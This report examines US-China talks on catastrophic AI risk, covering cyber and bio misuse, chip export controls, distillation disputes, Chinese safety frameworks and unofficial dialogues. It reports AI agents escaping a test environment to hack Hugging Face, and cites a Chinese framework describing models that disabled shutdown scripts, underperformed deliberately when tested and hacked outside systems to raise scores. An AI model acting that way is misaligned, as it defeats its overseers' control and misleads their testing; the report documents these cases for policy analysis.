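# Talks between the United States and China on catastrophic AI risk, and the case for keeping them quiet

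## The risks, the two sides and the kinds of talks

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and an accident or attack that begins with a system in one country can cause harm in the other. Scholars and former officials from both countries have met to discuss these dangers since 2019. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping returned to the subject at their summits in 2026. The public knows little about what happened at most of these meetings. Keeping the talks private lets people speak more freely and reduces the political risk to leaders at home, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check promises they don't know about.

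The most serious of these dangers is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems, through misuse, accident, loss of control or war. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

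### Four dangers that cross borders

A terrorist group or criminal gang could use a frontier model to help make a dangerous pathogen or break into computer networks. An engineered virus would spread across borders as covid-19 did, so strict American limits on what a chatbot may explain about pathogens protect Americans only while the group cannot get the same help from a model made elsewhere. To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which OpenAI keeps on for the public.

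Safeguards of that kind hold only while the developer runs the model. Luong found in *Two Loops* (2026) that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model, as AISI noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither country's own rules protect it from misuse of the other's models, whether by a gang running a downloaded Chinese model or by somebody using an American one against a Chinese bank.

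Accidents can also harm people who had no part in causing them. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, attributed the hack to a model that found unknown software flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Developers all over the world share models on Hugging Face, and Luong found that the largest model family there in March 2026 was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese developers were among the platform's heaviest users, but Chinese regulators had no power over the American test that went wrong.

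Armed forces could come to rely on AI to read radar, sort intelligence or recommend a strike. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If Soviet commanders had left that judgement to a machine, American lives would have depended on the quality of Soviet software, however careful the United States was with its own systems. Cyber operations add a newer version of the problem. A government that finds an autonomous intruder in its networks has to decide, perhaps quickly, whether a rival sent it or an AI agent strayed there on its own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and emergency procedures would help most here, where the risk is miscalculation. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government alerts the other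 to a serious AI incident.

The fourth danger makes the other three worse. Developers and governments that fear falling behind have a reason to cut testing short, and a country that tests longer may lose the lead to a rival with a less tested system. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) described a trap in which Americans and Chinese both skip safety measures because each side believes the other will not reciprocate. Some people who want to slow down also fear falling behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the US and the world".

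Tests and at least one real intrusion support the claims about the cyber danger, while the claims about the biological and nuclear dangers rest more on arguments about what capable systems would make possible.

### The rivalry in late 2026

The United States has a short lead over China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies also work with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

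Estimates of the gap in cyber ability, the skill that matters most for one kind of misuse, are close to that average. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Raw scores can make the gap look much larger. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government evaluation in July, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. But in October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on three of AISI's simulated networks as Claude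 Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

A lead of a few months makes diplomacy awkward. Each country soon has whatever dangerous abilities the other has, but the lead is still long enough for American officials to want to guard it and for Chinese officials to suspect that a proposal for shared restraint is a plan to keep China in second place. According to Lim and Kok, Chinese leaders say they take AI safety seriously but have objected to measures that could stop China from catching up.

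Export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, are the main American tool for protecting the lead. As Tang explained in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American companies may not sell their most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to American companies in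 those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also uses a new official term. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, while most other writers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

One legal route to China had stayed open for the H200, a somewhat older chip made by the American company Nvidia. The chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deliveries began slowly, and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported in July that, according to a Commerce official, only a "very small quantity"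 had reached China. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company had stopped these shipments too, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chip policy and diplomacy already affect each other. Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, so as to avoid a "blow up" with the Chinese government, Tang reported. Negotiators could go further and offer chips in return for safety commitments. Diplomats use the term "issue linkage" for bargains in which agreement on one subject depends on concessions on another.

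### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) describes how it works. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The expensive model has to answer each question only once, and the developer can reuse the answers as often as it likes. The practice is legal and common in many countries, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

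On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid behind a grey market of proxy services to get round American firms' regional blocks. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

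Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor beside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Some of the agencies' details also fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This mismatch is a reason to treat the details with care, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

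China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, said distillation was a normal practice that American firms also follow, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In the same statement, the spokesperson repeated that China was willing to hold the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed on.

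The two sides had already argued about this in private at meetings in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reported four months later. Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting where theft had occurred. Their answer was softer than the one their government gave publicly in September, but they made no concrete commitments, and the account comes from a single American official.

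### Who talks, and what they can keep back

In official talks, or Track I, government representatives meet in their official roles. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did so in New York on 20 September 2026. In unofficial talks, or Track II, scholars, former officials or company staff meet without speaking for their governments. In mixed talks, or Track 1.5, serving officials also take part, in a private capacity.

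Only officials can commit a government. Unofficial participants have more room to try out ideas because their suggestions won't be mistaken for government offers. This distinction is less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than the American participants. Those ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and they affect how others interpret it.

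Any of these meetings can be more or less open to view, and "confidential" is too loose a word for the difference. Participants and governments can withhold four separate things:

- That talks exist. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Beijing while reporters in Pakistan believed he was ill in bed.
- Who attends. Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers of AI safety meetings might announce only some of the participants' names.
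- What is said. The American warning in Chengdu, and the Chinese answer to it, stayed out of the press from July to November 2026.
- What is agreed. To end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy privately promised to take American missiles out of Turkey, and both governments kept the promise quiet for years.

Talks are secret when the public does not know they exist. They are discreet when people may know of them but the participants hold back some of the names, content or results. Kissinger's trip was secret, while the 2026 talks on AI are discreet. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for the AI talks two months ahead. In September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents, but he did not explain how it would work.

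A reason to withhold one of these things may not apply to the others. A scientist worried about their career at home has reason to want their name left off the list, or to speak under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not who said it. Neither requires hiding the conclusions. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to consider publishing a readout, a summary issued after the meeting. (Governments also issue readouts, each giving its own version.) Publishing conclusions can show Americans and Chinese that experts on the other side are worried too, which gives them less reason to assume that the other side won't match their precautions.

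The first of three questions is whether anyone can usefully discuss catastrophic AI risk with China while the two governments fight over chips and distillation. The second is whether discretion helps such talks and, if so, which of the four things is worth withholding. The third is how much rivals can safely tell each other about dangerous technology, judging by older exchanges over nuclear weapon locks, nuclear laboratories and crisis hotlines.

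## What Chinese institutions say and do about catastrophic AI risk

American officials who want to discuss catastrophic AI risk can find people in China to discuss it with. China's leaders mention the subject, a national standards committee writes about it in detail, and some of the country's best-known scientists have warned about it for years. But the government's guidance on these dangers isn't binding, and several ministries share responsibility for AI.

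### What the leaders have said

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set out their economic and social plans, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the party listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity but did not say which AI risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The Politburo, the party's senior policy body, was more direct in April 2025. After only its second study session on AI, it warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

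Xi has since taken up the subject himself. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

None of this is support for slowing AI development. When American AI executives called for a slower pace that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee wrote. Chinese leaders' statements are consistent with a proposal for the two countries to monitor dangerous models or warn each other of incidents, but not with one to pause development.

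### The national framework

The most detailed official writing comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework already covered frontier risks. The committee has revised it every September since.

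One danger that TC260 listed in the second version, from 2025, was a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (translation quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This means that people lose control over who can get dangerous knowledge. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the basics of such weapons, China Daily explained. The second version also added a principle on preventing AI systems from escaping their operators' control and an appendix that requires ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity law and policy, wrote that the principle was meant to guard against "runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development".

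The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and is more specific about how control could fail. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. It also calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks. One passage describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real outside systems to raise their scores. The last case closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, though TC260 named no company.

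The drafters also acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from China's own open-weight models and that the developers cannot repair every copy.

Yet TC260 also made the promotion of AI innovation its first priority, and companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still judge companies against it when supervising them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a recent change to the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to better risk monitoring but creates no new duties for AI developers.

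### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety," which in English usually means protection against accidents, and "security," which usually means protection against enemies. Chinese officials also use it for national and political security. On the title page of the 2026 framework, TC260 translated it as "safety" in the framework's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's own name.

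This can mislead negotiators into thinking they have agreed on a subject. TC260's list of the *anquan* risks of AI includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Suppose American officials propose a working group on "AI safety risks", with engineered viruses and runaway agents in mind. Their Chinese counterparts accept a group on *anquan* risks and open the first meeting with American chip controls. The Americans conclude that China is using safety as a pretext, while the Chinese officials can point to their national framework and say they have kept to the agenda.

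Misunderstandings can also arise over testing. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to carry out *anquan* assessments. Singer and colleagues found that these focused mainly on keeping out politically sensitive content, and Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cited research showing that political requirements have spread further into China's technical standards for generative AI. An American who hears that a Chinese chatbot has passed a "safety assessment" may think that someone tested whether it helps with pathogens.

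Negotiators can avoid much of this by naming particular harms. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua University scholar, did so in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He classed chips, computing power and export controls as areas of competition, and listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as dangers the two countries share.

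### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

In November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too, and by late 2024 groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It made choosing between the groups unnecessary because it is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

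The association's leading figures are well connected, and several have long worried about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, does not appear on the association's website but announced its creation internationally. Yao, Xue and others have also signed joint warnings with foreign scientists.

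The association has little power of its own. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it tested models itself or had a separate staff or budget. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's leaders say the government supports it, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English name.

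American rules also make contact harder. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations the government considers a security concern.

### What laboratories test and companies disclose

Some of the association's members do test models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that in July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a process for managing frontier risks, along with test results. The process sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or use.

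The laboratory tested recent models for dangers including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The cyberattack result is now out of date, because models have broken into whole simulated networks in AISI's 2026 tests.

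The laboratory also has a route into policy through its director, Zhou Bowen. He chairs a national standards group on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results. One vice-chair comes from the public security ministry's research institute, and another from a national evaluation centre that foreign researchers link to Chinese intelligence. An American laboratory that shared its testing methods with this group would have to assume that China's security services could read them.

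Chinese companies have made safety commitments but have shown less evidence of keeping them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, frontier developers pledged to publish the levels of risk at which they would take protective action. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign at first, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the three had kept the pledge, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version, but DeepSeek did not sign when it was renewed in July 2025.

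Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. These are real steps, but some become less effective once a company publishes a model's weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by 22 October.

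Concordia AI also runs its own tests and tracks the results over time. In the first quarter of 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models past a key threshold. A state-affiliated think tank has also published tests of coding models, which found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Chinese experts can therefore find and publish weaknesses, which gives American experts something concrete to discuss with them.

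### Plans to limit foreign access

The Chinese government is considering restricting the models that its companies give away. In June and July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that one motive was concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

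On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries followed with a formal proposal to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on the state's most sensitive data. EconoTimes reported that it would also ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

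AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the rules would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API). With an API, foreigners send requests to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can keep its safeguards on. If the final rules pushed companies from publishing weights towards API access, they would reduce misuse abroad, even if the ministries mainly wanted to protect Chinese technology. The effect may be small, though. Concordia AI concluded that the draft was "not the end of open weight".

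### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that China's safety language is mainly for foreign consumption. Their best evidence is CnAISDA, which launched in Paris with an English website and a name whose emphasis changes in translation. Even Singer and colleagues, who think its experts are sincere, concluded that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The frameworks fit this explanation less well. TC260 writes them for Chinese companies and regulators, and in the latest one it admits weaknesses in the open-weight models that China promotes abroad. The party also has a selfish reason to worry, since an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten its control over China. And a government that attends talks for prestige may still keep a modest agreement if breaking it would damage that prestige.

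A second argument is that China's real aim is relief from export controls. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, wrote before the September summit that access to technology and looser controls were "the issues China truly cares about", according to Asia Times (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were more diplomatic in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

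China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip complicates this argument. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan scholars put more blame on American conditions, such as testing the chips in the United States, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Either way, China did not take chips on whatever terms it could get. It probably wants looser controls and will ask for them in talks. But a government can want chips and also fear an AI-assisted attack on its banks, so the request alone wouldn't prove that the fear is feigned.

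The third argument, that the scientists who worry most don't make the decisions, is the hardest to answer. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. China can also regulate quickly when its leaders care about something. Since July 2026, any platform that hosts companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users has had to file a security assessment with the internet regulator. AI Under Heaven reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create such chatbots before the deadline. But neither the frameworks nor the amended Cybersecurity Law requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

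The scientists do have some influence. Chinese leaders often get technical advice from academics, and ideas that a few researchers raised in the late 2010s now appear in official documents. In 2021, an advisory body chaired by Xue called for AI to remain under human control, five years before Xi said the same in Washington. The 2026 framework repeats the Politburo's call for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. So far this influence has changed what the government says more than what it requires of companies. That is enough to make talks about shared dangers and incident warnings worthwhile, but American negotiators shouldn't assume China will impose costly limits on its developers.

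### Who could speak for China

American negotiators have to work out which Chinese bodies to deal with. Sun told China Daily that the two governments should identify the responsible departments, and that several might have to coordinate because AI affects so many fields. The table lists the main candidates. The last column is an inference from each body's duties and recent actions.

| Body | Its part in AI policy | What it would probably want from talks |
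|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Speaks for China abroad | Equal status and a role in setting global rules |
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates chatbots and guides the safety framework | Warning of cyber incidents, without foreign scrutiny of its content controls |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the industry and institutes that test models | Common test standards that don't slow Chinese companies |
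| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls and disputes over distillation | Looser American controls and no sanctions on Chinese companies |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and promotes AI | Secure supplies of chips and freedom to spread AI through industry |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates cybercrime | Help against criminals, and control over what it shares about its cases |
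| The armed forces | Use AI in weapons and command systems | Fewer false alarms, without revealing what their systems can do |

The choice of Chinese counterpart would shape the talks. If the Ministry of Commerce leads, chips will come up early, and the ministry can offer its own concessions on exports. The ministry would be less useful if an AI agent from a Chinese server broke into an American power company. The Cyberspace Administration and the police would be better placed to trace the intrusion, the developer would know how to stop the agent, and the armed forces might need to assure the Americans that they had not launched an attack. If these bodies disagreed about what to admit, only a more senior leader could decide.

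Chinese officials have a similar difficulty knowing whom to contact in Washington, where the Treasury secretary leads the AI talks but the government's model-testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. An incident channel therefore needs a named office on each side, with authority to answer before every ministry has agreed on the wording. Scholars such as Xue and Fu may be able to tell American colleagues which Chinese office could answer in an emergency, though they can't speak for the government themselves.

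## Unofficial and confidential talks on AI since 2019

Experts from China and the West now meet often to discuss AI. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Jay Kimmel, September 2026) reports that Concordia AI had counted 12 series of these unofficial talks. Three series show how differently organisers handle publicity. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University published nothing about their dialogue for its first few years but now discuss it openly. Staff of American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023 without telling the public. A group of senior scientists has published a signed statement after each of its meetings.

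### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Brookings researchers attending a security forum at Tsinghua asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold regular talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), written by members of both teams, reports that 11 rounds had taken place by January 2025, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. The Minderoo Foundation, founded by the businessman Andrew Forrest, pays for the work.

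Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Joe Biden, led the American team, which also included specialists in war games and AI policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the Chinese team could call on close to 30 experts, though not all of them came to every round. The two teams mainly discussed military AI, including how weapons identify targets, how accidents could escalate and who decides on a nuclear launch.

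The members agreed at the start to keep the talks private. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, thought that the privacy and the dinners around the meetings built trust. The teams also exchanged memos before the first rounds, and he thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't know how easily an AI system can mistake a fishing boat for a warship, they will expect China to use such systems early and will feel pressure to rush out their own. A Chinese memo that describes the fault correctly removes one reason to hurry, but it shows only what Chinese scholars know, not that the Chinese armed forces test for the fault. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the dialogue's war games, said in 2025 that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish policies on military AI, as the United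 States had done.

Schneider's games began as short scenarios, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident. She wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident, which let participants discuss it without defending their own government. Later the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers worried each side most.

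The teams also found they used the same words to mean different things. A working group spent months on terms such as "meaningful human control", and in August 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the group learned most by asking why the two sides defined a term differently. Xiao said the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged them by publishing a shared nuclear glossary in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

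By mid-2026 the dialogue was public enough for Xiao to appear on stage at a United Nations conference with David Edelman, an American member who had worked in government. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that the two governments did not trust each other on these issues and that the dialogue rested on mutual interest. He said it let experts work through ideas that officials had no time for, while governments kept "total deniability in the outcomes". He didn't credit the dialogue with any particular policy. He put more weight on what Americans had heard from the Chinese side, including worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and an admission that the technology was moving faster than the Chinese government could. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, said that progress came in sudden steps after rounds that seemed to achieve nothing.

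Xiao was more openly disappointed by the limits. She thought the experts had come to understand and trust one another, but said that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder.

### Company staff in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024.

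According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the participants discussed the risks of AI, how to increase investment in safety research, and policy proposals connected with that year's UN Security Council meeting on AI and the British AI summit. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) listed misinformation and threats to social cohesion among the shared concerns. These subjects are awkward to agree on with Chinese institutions because China censors chatbots for political reasons.

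These accounts all retell the Financial Times report but differ over what governments did. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* that the organisers briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost wrote that the three governments supported the meetings, which is a stronger claim. Both versions rely on one unnamed negotiator. It seems the companies at least did not hide the meetings from their governments.

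The large Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind knew of the talks but did not attend. This made the meetings lopsided, because an American engineer could describe a safeguard their company used, but nobody on the Chinese side could promise that ByteDance would use it too.

Nobody elected these companies to conduct diplomacy, and they have money at stake in the rules they discuss. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that they run themselves, so they would gain from an international standard that discouraged companies from publishing model weights, while many Chinese developers would lose. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to know who proposed such a standard, even if it is a good idea. Governments can't leave the companies out, because the companies' staff know the most about how frontier models behave. The Carnegie Endowment recommended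 in May 2026 that the American government use developers' expertise in talks with China while staying alert to their interests. The White House may have been able to do this in Geneva, if someone briefed it properly, but Congress and the public could not.

The revelation did little visible harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. Participants were planning further talks on technical ways to align AI systems with laws and social norms. But none of the three accounts describes an agreement, and the participants published no summary that would let outsiders judge whether the meetings had achieved anything.

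### The scientists' open statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are far more open. Four scientists convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. In the statement from that meeting, IDAIS (2023) called for governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits. It asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists also wanted "clear red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not yet define them.

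They defined five at their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
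- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed alongside the four founders, as did Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. The open meeting in Beijing therefore drew senior people from Chinese companies, unlike the private meetings in Geneva.

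On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". However, officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and the co-host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is itself state-backed.

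The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds" below each red line. A model that stayed below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to make a detailed case that the system was safe, which independent experts would audit. The scientists also wanted countries to report AI incidents to one another and to fund research on ways to check each other's claims. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception. The scientists wrote that some AI systems had by then shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for red lines that an international body could help verify.

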